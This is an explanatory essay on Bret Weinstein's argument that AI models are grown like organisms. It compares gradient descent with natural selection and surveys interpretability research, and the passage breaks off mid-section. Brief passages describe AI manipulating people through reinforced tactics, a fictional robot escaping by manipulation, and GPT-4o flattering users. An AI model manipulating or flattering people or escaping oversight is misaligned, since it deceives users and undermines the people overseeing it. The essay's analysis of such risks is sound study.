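# Bret Weinstein's argument that AI systems are grown like evolved organisms, not engineered

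## What does Weinstein say about how AI systems come into being?

Bret Weinstein is an American evolutionary biologist and podcaster. He argues that the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are closer to living things than to machines, and that their builders therefore can't fully understand them or predict what they will do. He has been making this argument since the winter of 2022–23, mostly in long podcast conversations. "Grown, not engineered" is a summary of his argument, not a quotation.

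Weinstein wrote his doctoral thesis on evolutionary trade-offs, where an organism can improve one trait only by giving up some of another. He later taught at The Evergreen State College in Washington State, and the science review Inference describes his subject as evolutionary patterns in complex dynamic systems. He and his wife, the biologist Heather Heying, host *DarkHorse*, a weekly livestream on science and current affairs. He comes to AI from outside the field. He expected technical people to hear "a biologist out of his depth", and said he disagreed with that judgment.

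He mostly has in mind large language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how likely each word or word fragment in their vocabulary is to come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, using billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. An automatic process called training sets them, starting from random values. The training program gives the model a passage from an enormous collection of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, usually by gradient descent. It repeats this an immense number of times. Later rounds adjust the same parameters toward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and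 the measure of success, and they write the training program, but they do not write the parameters that the finished model's behaviour depends on.

### The statements in order

Weinstein first discussed the subject publicly at length in a conversation with podcast host Joe Rogan. It must have taken place between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 did, because he discusses ChatGPT and refers to GPT-4 as still to come. In the transcript, OGJRE's *What ChatGPT Could Mean for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes ChatGPT fairly accurately as a predictive model trained on a huge body of written language, and says it is clearly not conscious. But he compares it to a child, who hears adults talking, tries out sounds, then words, clusters of words and finally sentences, and becomes a conscious individual by doing something "that isn't all that far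 from" what ChatGPT does. He reasons that since nobody knows how this happens in children, nobody can be sure that developers haven't started AI on the same path.

Weinstein also told Rogan about a paper he wrote in 2016 and never published. It proposed that one could reach artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad competence of a human being) by giving computers a childlike play environment for language and then exposing them to a very large dataset. He thought ChatGPT was "in the ballpark" of that. The paper included a safeguard, which he called a metamorphosis architecture. Suppose engineers build artificial frogs to clear a waterway and let them learn on the job. The frogs might learn something unwanted when they are already loose and breeding, so the engineers build them to remain tadpoles until a human being permits the change. Weinstein conceded that a system that feels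 like a person might talk somebody into removing the barrier. The safeguard is also not much use if people can't tell when a system is about to become dangerous. Breeding is easy to observe in frogs, but in the same conversation Weinstein worried that general intelligence could arrive without anybody noticing.

*DarkHorse* returned to the subject several times that spring. On 25 March 2023, in *#167*, Weinstein and Heying asked how worried people should be, and Weinstein described three kinds of AI that could cause trouble: malevolent, misaligned and deranging. About a week later, in *#168*, they discussed whether a moratorium was the right response. They were responding to the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and to an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI could end humanity and who wanted AI development shut down altogether.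 According to the show notes, Weinstein and Heying ended *#174* in May by inviting Yudkowsky to debate language models and "complex vs. complicated systems". Weinstein's argument has since relied mainly on that distinction. Weinstein and Heying's *The Dawn of AGI*, a conversation with the writer Alexandros Marinos from about the same time, covered the broader question of where AI is heading and how people should react.

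In February 2025, back with Rogan, he described AI as nearing a threshold. According to the machine-made transcript in Speak's *#2269*, he said that machines so far had been "hyper complicated but not complex" and were "just about to cross that threshold", if they had not crossed it already. He believed AI had the characteristics of true complexity, "or at least" a primordial form of it. On 12 May 2025 he debated AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions) on *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, and no longer hedged. *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025), a digest by Podcasts Distilled, describes AI as already past the threshold, as a complex adaptive system, and quotes him: "We've created a new species".

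His fullest statement dates from late 2025, again with Rogan. In the machine-made summary of *Joe Rogan Experience #2408*, he calls AI the first technology to pass from the highly complicated to the truly complex, and adds, "This is kind of like the first biology we ever built." He says it will do emergent things, and the people who programmed it will not know when these things happen or what they mean. The exact wording depends on that one summary, but the commentator Brian Joondeph, who heard the same interview, reports similar claims. In *Is a transhuman future taking shape while we look the other way?*, Joondeph (2025) writes that Weinstein described AI as a living system rather than a tool, complex and not just complicated, that would behave unpredictably.

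According to StationLM's *The Games We Play* (2026), Weinstein returned to the theme on 8 April 2026, when he and Heying discussed Mythos. This Anthropic model could exploit previously unknown software flaws, and the company was then withholding it from release. They concluded that complex systems call for humility, and they counted AI as one, along with geopolitics and personal relationships.

### Complicated and complex

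The distinction is part of a four-level scale from the May 2025 discussion, as outlined in Video Highlight's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE*. The examples here are standard textbook examples.

| Rung | What marks it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Predictable at a glance | A lever |
| Complicated | Many parts, but deterministic, so an expert can master it | A mechanical clock |
| Complex | Interacting parts make the behaviour unpredictable | The weather |
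| Complex adaptive | Unpredictable, and it also evolves | A rainforest |

Weinstein thinks technologists treat AI as complicated, like a clock, when it is complex, like a rainforest. He says people who have become very good at complicated things carry their confidence over to complex ones, where it does damage. His standing example is medicine, where he says doctors intervene in the body as if repairing a machine and cause harm they did not expect. He also argues that because AI comes on a screen, like other software, it "triggers all of our complicated instincts". In February 2025, his example of this attitude was Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, who had promised that the Stargate data-centre project would lead to tailor-made cancer vaccines. In May, Weinstein recommended giving up on blueprints and instead building a prototype, watching what it does, and correcting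 course the way a surfer does on a wave.

The ladder's dividing line is a problem because determinism does not separate clocks from weather. A double pendulum (one rod swinging from the end of another) has two moving parts and obeys Newton's laws exactly, yet after a short while nobody can predict where it will be. A language model is arithmetic. With its parameters fixed and the random choice among likely words switched off, the same input should give the same output every time. Taken literally, the ladder would therefore class a finished model as complicated, the classification Weinstein wants to overturn.

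His point survives in a different form, as a claim about whether anyone can work out what a system will do without running it. A clockmaker can do that from the drawings. A model with billions of parameters has no comparable drawings, only the numbers, so researchers mostly have to run it to find out how it will respond. How far interpretability research has changed that, and how much developers can forecast anyway, are empirical questions. This claim is about the limits of present knowledge, which can change, so it is much weaker than the claim that AI has permanently crossed a threshold in nature.

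### A child, an organism and a species

Weinstein draws on biology in three ways and shifts between them in conversation. It helps to separate them because each would need different evidence.

When Weinstein likens a model to a child, he is talking about how a single individual learns. He makes the comparison again in the late-2025 interview, describing AI as a child exposed to data and running experiments to understand the world. This isn't evolution, because a child learning to talk does not compete with variants of itself, and its genes don't change. Weinstein emphasizes this distinction in his own account of human biology. In February 2025 he told Rogan that human beings have a "software layer" which lets the same genome serve a hunter-gatherer or a city dweller, and that this layer adapts far faster than genes do. Training fits with the software layer in that scheme, if it fits anywhere.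 In the first Rogan conversation, the conclusion he drew from the child comparison was only about whether consciousness might appear without warning.

Weinstein compares the finished AI system to an organism. He says complexity and biology "have a very close relationship", and so one should expect AI, like a body or an ecosystem, to produce surprises, side effects and behaviour that nobody can predict from the parts. This resemblance doesn't show that AI systems are grown, because things that nobody grew, such as weather, can also be complex. Systems built from engineered software can also surprise people. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in a market full of trading programs that human programmers had written in the ordinary way, and investigators spent months working out what had happened.

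The comparison of AI to a new species is the boldest of the three, and it concerns populations. According to Video Highlight's outline of the May 2025 debate, AIs create an evolutionary environment in which they adapt to fill niches, and they may come to function like a new form of life. The outline seldom names the speaker, but the vocabulary is plainly Weinstein's. This is also the one comparison for which he has supplied a test, though he did not apply it to AI. He told Rogan in February 2025 that selection sorts everything in the universe, even the pebbles on a beach, but becomes adaptive in the biological sense only when combined with heredity. A bat biases the universe toward making more bats, while a red dwarf star does not bias it toward making more red dwarf stars. Anyone who calls AIs a species should therefore be able to say what AIs inherit, from what, and whether inheriting it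 leads to more copies. Companies do retire models that sell badly and build on those that sell well, which is a kind of selection, but it is much less obvious that anything in that process counts as heredity.

Someone could accept any one of these comparisons and reject the other two. For example, a model might learn somewhat as a child does without being a species. Weinstein tends to make all three comparisons within a few minutes, and the comparison to a child, which is quite plausible, makes the comparison to a species seem more plausible to listeners.

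### The argument, written out

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for "grown, not engineered" runs like this:

1. A model acquires its abilities through training on a great mass of language. Its makers do not write them in.
2. A system that acquires its abilities in this way is complex, in the sense of the ladder.
3. Nobody can predict what a complex system will do, and people who approach it as a complicated machine will misread it.
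4. Therefore the makers of AI systems can neither fully understand them nor foresee what they will do.

Weinstein often states the third premise outright. He also states the conclusion, most plainly in late 2025. He gives the first premise in substance when he describes next-word prediction and compares AI to a child. The reader has to supply the second premise. Weinstein says that AI is complex and, on other occasions, that it learns like a child, but in the statements gathered here he does not say that it is complex *because* of how it learns. Without that link, the way models come into being plays no part in the argument.

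Weinstein comes closest to supplying a mechanism in the first Rogan conversation. Rogan had brought up *Ex Machina*, a film in which a robot charms a man into helping it escape and then leaves him to die. Weinstein answered that something like this was partly inevitable with a program that has no idea what it is doing and is only "striving to do it better". If a tactic happens to work on people by exploiting a weakness, it counts as a success and training reinforces it, even if no programmer intended the manipulation or knows about it. Training could produce behaviour that nobody designed in this way, which is a better argument for his view than the word "complex" is.

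An alternative to the second premise is that AI systems are unpredictable mainly because of what happens after training, when millions of people and a growing number of other programs interact with them. Some of Weinstein's remarks in May 2025 fit this explanation, since he described the new "species" as evolving through its exchanges with human beings. Hand-written software can also become unpredictable through such interactions, as the 2010 crash shows. On this reading, AI is complex, but not because nobody wrote its parameters.

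The third premise is too strong. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular afternoon three months away, but they do well a few days ahead, and they know that July will be warmer than January. Living things are often even more predictable. Parents don't know how their daughter's brain assembles grammar, but they can expect her to speak in sentences by about age three. They can also expect an acorn to grow into an oak. So something can be grown and still develop in ways people can foresee. People can predict what organisms will do because they have watched many earlier ones of the same kind. The worry about AI has to be that each new model differs from earlier ones in ways that matter, and the comparison with a child does not show this.

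Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, draws the contrast with ordinary software more explicitly than Weinstein, describing AIs as grown rather than built. A chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". A programmer can usually find the lines that make conventional software misbehave, because a person wrote them for a reason, but a misbehaving model has no such lines. Its developers understand the process that produced its numbers, but they can't infer from this what the numbers do. This supplies the support the second premise lacked, without requiring a theory of complex systems or supposing that AI is alive. Weinstein could have made the same point in February 2025, when he explained to Rogan that people no longer program computers in binary but write in a language they can read, which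 a compiler turns into binary. He was illustrating how genomes might store information. Applied to AI, the example leads almost directly to Soares's contrast, since a trained model consists of machine-level numbers with no readable program behind them.

### What he infers about danger

By the May 2025 debate, Weinstein had expanded his three categories of 2023 to five threats. Podcasts Distilled and The Diary Of CEO's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025) list the same five. He worries least about malevolent AI. The second threat is misaligned AI, the sorcerer's apprentice problem, in which a system does what somebody asked for instead of what they wanted. The standard example, which came up in the debate, is a machine that turns everything into paper clips. The third is the derangement of the human intellect, which covers deepfakes and the loss of any shared way to tell what is true. The other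 two are huge economic disruption, in which AI empowers criminals as well as other people, and the acceleration of demographic processes that end in large conflicts. He accepted that the potential for good was infinite, but thought the potential for bad was "a bigger infinity".

Only some of the dangers on this list depend on how AI systems come into being. Misalignment is one, because there would be much less to fear from it if engineers could write a model's goals in directly and check them afterwards. Deepfakes and mass unemployment could happen either way, since a fully engineered, perfectly transparent program could forge a video or replace a bookkeeper just as well. Someone could therefore reject the biological comparison and still share most of Weinstein's alarm, and accepting the comparison is not in itself a reason to expect wars.

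The chapter list for *The Next Phase of Human Evolution*, Weinstein's interview with the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible, includes the heading "Overhyped Fears of LLM AI", which hints that he may be less alarmed than all this suggests. But the heading could summarise Keating's opinion rather than Weinstein's, and it is weak evidence compared with what Weinstein told Rogan and Bartlett in 2025.

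A sharper complaint comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and considers human extinction from AI a serious near-term possibility. Shapira objects that it is odd for Weinstein to name threats to humanity's existence and then dismiss regulation. Weinstein could partly defend himself with complex systems theory, since a confident rule imposed on a system that nobody understands may well backfire. But building ever larger models is also a confident intervention, and a pause would reduce the number of such interventions. His distrust of regulators also seems to have a source unrelated to AI. In the February 2025 conversation he called the American system of government "a racket from one end to the other", and said he wanted a country that governs "as lightly as possible" but very well. He does not oppose every restraint, since the tadpoles in his 2016 paper were to stay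 tadpoles until a human decided otherwise. He has not said who that human should be, or who would make a company wait for the decision.

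## Is training a language model like evolution?

Evolution by natural selection has stated conditions, so we can check whether training meets them. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces the usual summaries of these conditions back to Darwin and identifies their core as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* similarly lists variation, inheritance and reproduction. Suppose some wolves in a population have longer legs than others, long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups, and long legs help a wolf catch enough food to raise more of them. The next generation will then have slightly longer legs on average. Nobody has to know that longer legs are better, and wolves' need for longer legs doesn't make the mutations that lengthen them more likely.

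The comparison needs to be strict because evolutionary terms are easy to apply to other subjects. In *Biology don't care* (Pharyngula, 2026), the biologist PZ Myers complained that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

Here is how natural selection compares with gradient descent:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | A population, over generations | One set of parameters, over many steps |
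| Where a change comes from | Mutation and recombination, blind to what would help | A calculation of which way the error falls |
| What decides whether it lasts | How many offspring its carriers leave | No test: the program applies every step |
| What carries over | Genes, copied with occasional errors | All the parameters, slightly adjusted |
| What counts as success | Leaving more copies | A score that people chose |

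Take a model with a single parameter, w, whose error is (w − 3)², so that it does best when w is 3. Training starts at w = 1, where the error is 4. The slope of the error there is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, which means that the error falls as w rises. The rule for each step is:

new w = w − (step size × slope of the error)

With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.4 and the error drops from 4 to 2.56. The slope is now −3.2, so the next step is a little shorter. It takes w to 1.72 and the error to about 1.64.

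A blind mutation of the same size is as likely to lower w to 0.6 as to raise it to 1.4, and at 0.6 the error is 5.76. Selection can still make progress by discarding the bad mutations. With one parameter, only half the attempts are wasted, which is not a serious handicap.

With a billion parameters, a random step is at an enormous disadvantage because it is spread thinly over a billion directions at right angles to one another. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyper-ES* that as the number of parameters grows, even the best of a limited set of random directions ends up almost at right angles to the one that reduces the error fastest. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 at a right angle. For a random direction among n parameters, its typical size is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.000025 for a billion.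 A small random step therefore changes the error by roughly one forty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it increases the error. Picking the best of a million random directions raises the cosine only to about 0.00015. Finding the gradient takes only about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model, because backpropagation works backwards through the network's arithmetic and finds the slope for every parameter at once.

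### Can mutation do the same job?

Despite those odds, the two methods are closely related. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues analysed a simple evolutionary scheme in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). A program changes every parameter of a network by a small random amount. It keeps the change if the error doesn't rise. If the error does rise, it keeps the change with probability e^(−β × rise), where a larger β means stricter selection. They proved that, as the mutations shrink toward zero, the network changes just as it would under gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise and leaves plain gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

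The one-parameter model shows why. Selection keeps the jumps to 1.4 and discards the jumps to 0.6, so w moves by an average of 0.2 per attempt, in the same direction as following the slope would move it.

This proof is the best support for the comparison. Selection turns blind mutations into movement down the slope, so the blindness of mutation does not by itself make evolution a different kind of process from gradient descent. But the proof covers only the direction of that movement, not how many failed attempts it takes. Whitelam and colleagues also stress that a single network is enough, with no population, so they are equating gradient descent with trial and error, which is only part of Darwin's process.

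Researchers have since trained real language models using populations, through a family of methods called evolution strategies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model in each round, added different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then adjusted the original model's parameters by the average of the 30 noise patterns, weighted by score. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The share of puzzles solved by a three-billion-parameter model rose from 10 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best gradient-based result on the same model. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch this way,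 with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a network of a different design trained by gradient descent.

So an evolutionary method can build a language model, at least a small one, but it differs from biological evolution. After each round, the program discards all the copies and makes new ones from the single updated original, so no copy has descendants. The program also moves the original away from copies that score below average. A wolf that dies young leaves no pups, but its death doesn't push the other wolves' genes in the opposite direction. The method uses the population to estimate a gradient, and Sarkar and colleagues prove that, if the noise is small enough, the update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows.

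Evolution strategies also change a model differently from gradient-based training. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row, once with an evolution strategy and once with a gradient-based method, GRPO. Accuracy was similar, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far. Most of that distance was a random walk through directions that hardly mattered to the task, similar to what biologists call neutral drift, the accumulation of mutations that make no difference to survival. The random walk still did harm, lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the gradient-tuned model finished at 78.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes the same kind of forgetting, with even larger drift. If such drift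 is what an evolutionary history looks like in a network, the gradient-tuned model has much less of it, since GRPO left about 88 per cent of the parameters practically unchanged.

Blind changes work much better once a model has had most of its training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took large pretrained models, made up to 5,000 random changes to the parameters, kept the best 50 or so variants and let them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat the standard tuning methods. With small or untrained models, they found that good variants were so rare that finding them took something like gradient descent. Even the success with large models may have little to do with changing the parameters. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the parameters unchanged, added a random bias to the model's output scores,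 and then selected and voted as before. They got the same gains or better on most reasoning tasks.

The methods above set out to imitate evolution, but the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that ordinary training is evolution too. Their 2026 essay in the journal *Nordlyd*, *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, calls language models "Darwinian creatures", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for organisms whose behaviour natural selection has fixed before birth. In their scheme, the population is the space of all possible parameter settings, each gradient step is a small mutation, the environment is human text, and a model survives if it predicts that text well. They are responding to researchers who take language models as proof that a child could learn grammar without any inborn knowledge of it. If training is evolution, the models don't prove this, because evolution could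 supply the inborn knowledge.

The scheme doesn't fit their own definition, which is blind variation and environmental selection in populations across generations. A gradient step isn't blind, and a space of possible settings isn't a population, since only one set of settings exists at a time. Their claim that models go through more generations than the whole history of life is also far off. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took roughly a hundred thousand training steps, and a bacterial lineage dividing once a day would pass that number in under three centuries. The essay is more convincing about the finished product. A model whose behaviour is already in place and doesn't change with use is quite like a spider that can spin a web without practice.

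### Evolution or childhood?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are also inconsistent about what a model's genome is. They first say that the parameters vary as genes do, but later treat the network's layout, which engineers choose, as the "digital genome". Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, bases his case against the evolutionary comparison on this distinction between parameters and layout.

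*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes evolution as an outer loop of selection around an inner loop of learning. Animals learn throughout their lives, and nearly everything they learned is lost when they die. Selection then makes a slight change to the genes of the species. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Human culture preserves some of what each generation learned, but the genome doesn't record it. AI developers do nothing comparable. The equivalent would be to start millions of models from scratch, let each one learn for a billion steps, delete them all and then make one small edit to the training code.

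In another essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares the genome to the training code, the connections between brain cells to the parameters, and the momentary firing of those cells to the activity inside a model as it handles a prompt. Evolution edits the genome, which then has to build a brain that learns, whereas gradient descent edits the parameters directly. On this account, training a model is like one creature growing up. That agrees with Weinstein's comparison to a child, which therefore counts against his comparison to a species, at least if the evolving is supposed to happen during training.

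Pope wanted to reassure people who infer from human evolution that AI will suddenly leap ahead or end up with goals its makers never intended. Humans like ice cream, for instance, though it didn't exist when their tastes evolved, so evolution had no chance to discourage the liking. Pope advises people training AI not to reward bad behaviour. He admits this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model and nobody knows exactly what it rewards. This is a large admission because it bears on Weinstein's worry about manipulation. He fears that training will reinforce whatever happens to work on people, which requires only a reward that its makers don't fully understand.

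Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, thinks Pope goes too far in ruling out evolution as evidence of any kind. In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he argues that if a precedent counts only when the same mechanism is at work, we would have to reject most arguments from precedent. That is a reasonable point about forecasting, but it doesn't make the mechanisms of evolution and training any more alike.

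Pope's account is weaker when it comes to newborns. A baby is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a model starts as random numbers in an engineered layout. Training therefore has to supply some of what evolution supplied to the child, which may be part of why models need so much text. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro estimate that reading GPT-3's training material without a break would take about 2,855 years, far longer than any childhood. Pope seems right about how the information gets into a model, but the amount of it supports the linguists' argument.

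### Little experiments

In *When it Comes to AI* (November 2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes the comparison to a child. He disputes Weinstein's remark to Rogan that a language model is "running little experiments" to discover what it should say if it wants certain things to happen. Newport accepts that a model picks up the meanings of words somewhat as a baby does, but he says the model is static once training ends. The same unchanging network produces every word of every answer, so he argues that it can't experiment, want anything or learn. He calls Weinstein's method pre-modern because, in his account, Weinstein watched what the system did, made up a story to explain it, and drew his conclusions from the story without looking inside the system.

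Newport is right about the network behind a chatbot. Conversation doesn't change its parameters, though the company may train a later version on what was said. He is also right about the first and longest stage of training, in which the model predicts existing text. Its predictions don't affect what comes next, so it can't learn what would have happened if it had said something else.

Newport leaves out training by trial and reward, which works differently. In GRPO, the method Hoy and colleagues used, the training program has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. It then adjusts the parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. In their experiment, 200 practice puzzles were enough to raise success at Countdown from 20.5 to 74.5 per cent. "Little experiments" is a fair name for this, as long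 as it isn't taken to mean that the model wants the reward. Weinstein's mistake is mostly that he describes the finished model as doing what happened during its training.

Agents narrow the gap further, as one of Newport's readers pointed out in a comment. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try something else. Some agents also keep notes in a file and read them at the start of the next task. If an agent notes today that the database must be started before running the tests, it will behave differently tomorrow, although its parameters are the same. Newport writes that a language model has no updatable model of its world, which is true of the network alone but not of the network combined with its notes. Still, this kind of learning is limited to what fits in the notes and is lost if the file is deleted. Newport also claims that models do not plan, but researchers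 have found evidence against this by studying what happens inside them.

### Selection among products

If evolution has a counterpart in AI, it may lie outside any single training run. A forum comment, *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, and learning within a lifetime to the training loop. Weinstein's talk of AIs adapting to fill niches also makes more sense at the level of the field, so the three conditions deserve a separate test there.

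AI products vary, and some do better than others, but the comparison with evolution is weak on inheritance. A successful chatbot runs as more copies, but the copies are identical, so selection can't favor one over another. The differences are between versions, and as Pope notes, developers train each new model from scratch. What passes from version to version goes mostly through people, as code, data and know-how, although developers sometimes train a new model on an old one's answers. Features of a successful car pass to its successors and to rival makes in much the same way, and few people would call cars a species because of it.

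Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, come much closer to evolution. Anyone can download one, train it a little further and publish the result. The new model starts with all of its parent's parameters, so it closely resembles the parent, but it differs somewhat from its siblings. People make the most new versions of the models they like best. Open-weight models therefore have variation, heredity and unequal reproduction in a fairly literal sense. A popular one even passes the test Weinstein set with his bat, since it biases the world toward more models like itself. The models need human help to reproduce, but so does maize, whose seeds stay on the cob unless somebody removes them.

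There is a real but limited case for saying that AI systems evolve, based on what people do with models after training them. Fitness in this population means appealing to people, which isn't the same as being good for them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, though nobody had asked it to. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The pressure came through training in that case, but competition for customers has the same effect.

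### A closer comparison: breeding

People design a good deal of a language model. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro list the layers of the network, the mechanism that relates words to one another, the way the model splits text into pieces, and the goal of predicting the next piece. Developers also choose the data and the rewards, and they write rules of behaviour in plain language, which some use directly in training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and those judgments guide the training. Although people write the rules, training changes the model's parameters in whatever way makes its answers score better.

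Selective breeding is a better analogy for AI development than natural selection, because somebody chooses the goal and can still be surprised by the result. A cattle breeder who wants more milk breeds most from the cows that produce the most, but she doesn't write their genes and may know nothing about them. Selecting for one trait can also bring others with it. Dog breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The analogy is nearly literal when a company trains several versions of a model, tests them and builds on the best.

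The comparison with breeding fits a single training run less well, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to turn up, while gradient descent calculates a useful change directly. But both favour whatever performs well, and neither requires anyone to understand how the result works. This similarity matters most to Weinstein's argument, and it is enough to support his first premise even if training isn't evolution.

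People who train models also have advantages that no breeder ever had. They can save a complete copy of a model at any stage of training, return to it, change one thing and train it again from there. They can read every number inside the model, though this is far from enough to understand what the numbers do.

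## How much can researchers see of what happens inside a model?

Weinstein is right that a language model's developers don't know how it does most of what it does. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that anyone looking inside a model sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the strategies a model picks up in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the same reason as Soares, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

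Having every parameter doesn't help much, because a single parameter means almost nothing by itself. If a parameter is 0.3, the program multiplies one unit's activity by 0.3 and adds the result to another unit's input. To know what that achieves, you would have to know what both units represent, which depends on thousands of other parameters.

Studying what each unit, or neuron, responds to mostly fails in language models, because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three topics. Football activates the first neuron, chess activates the second, and cookery activates both. Someone watching only the first neuron would see it respond to football and recipes, with no apparent connection between them. The two neurons together still distinguish the topics, except when a text covers both football and chess, which produces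 the same pattern as cookery. If such texts are rare, the network can represent the third topic without an extra neuron and with few errors.

Researchers call this superposition, and they think it's a major reason neurons are hard to read. It works much better with thousands of neurons than with two, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions almost at right angles to one another, and each can stand for something different. The same geometry makes random mutations very inefficient in a large network. In one small model, researchers found more than 4,000 recognisable patterns in a layer of 512 neurons, for things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

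Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in 2026 that neurons may mix fewer unrelated concepts than they seem to. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he re-examined a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats, and concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. One neuron in an old image network is weak evidence about today's language models, but the example suggests that a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things because people have misread it.

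### From activity to circuits

The main way around superposition is to look for patterns across many neurons, called features. The most developed version is by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, and it has four steps:

1. **Record the activity.** Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save what its neurons do at each layer.
2. **Break it into features.** They train a replacement model to reproduce that activity from a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Its training minimises reconstruction error + λ × feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.
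3. **Trace the connections.** For a given prompt, the effect of one feature on another is its activity times the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 1 to that feature's input. A program draws all these effects as a graph and removes the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
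4. **Alter a feature.** The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers return to the original, turn a feature up or down, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary even when the labels look sensible. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders, simpler relatives of the replacement model, to extract features from networks with random parameters. In many settings these features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a sensible label doesn't prove that a feature has a function in the model.

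Researchers can reach a full explanation of very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers (the network design behind most language models) had learned modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 is 2. This research used the equivalent of a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 is 7.

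The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes one rotation followed by another. For numbers a and b and a frequency w, it uses the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and then in effect scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. With one frequency, the best wrong answer still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by deleting parts of the network's activity and checking the effect on its answers.

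Nobody programmed trigonometry into this network. It learned its method through gradient descent, as language models do, and people still understood it completely. So being grown through training doesn't by itself make a system impossible to understand.

The result took a lot of work for a network that does one sum, and other researchers found that some networks do that sum on the clock face by a different method. Three years later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still explaining how training arrives at these frequencies from random starting values. Today's language models are tens of thousands to millions of times larger. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and that year Anthropic extracted millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Researchers then had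 something like a list of the model's parts, but no account of how the parts work together.

### A state capital and a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

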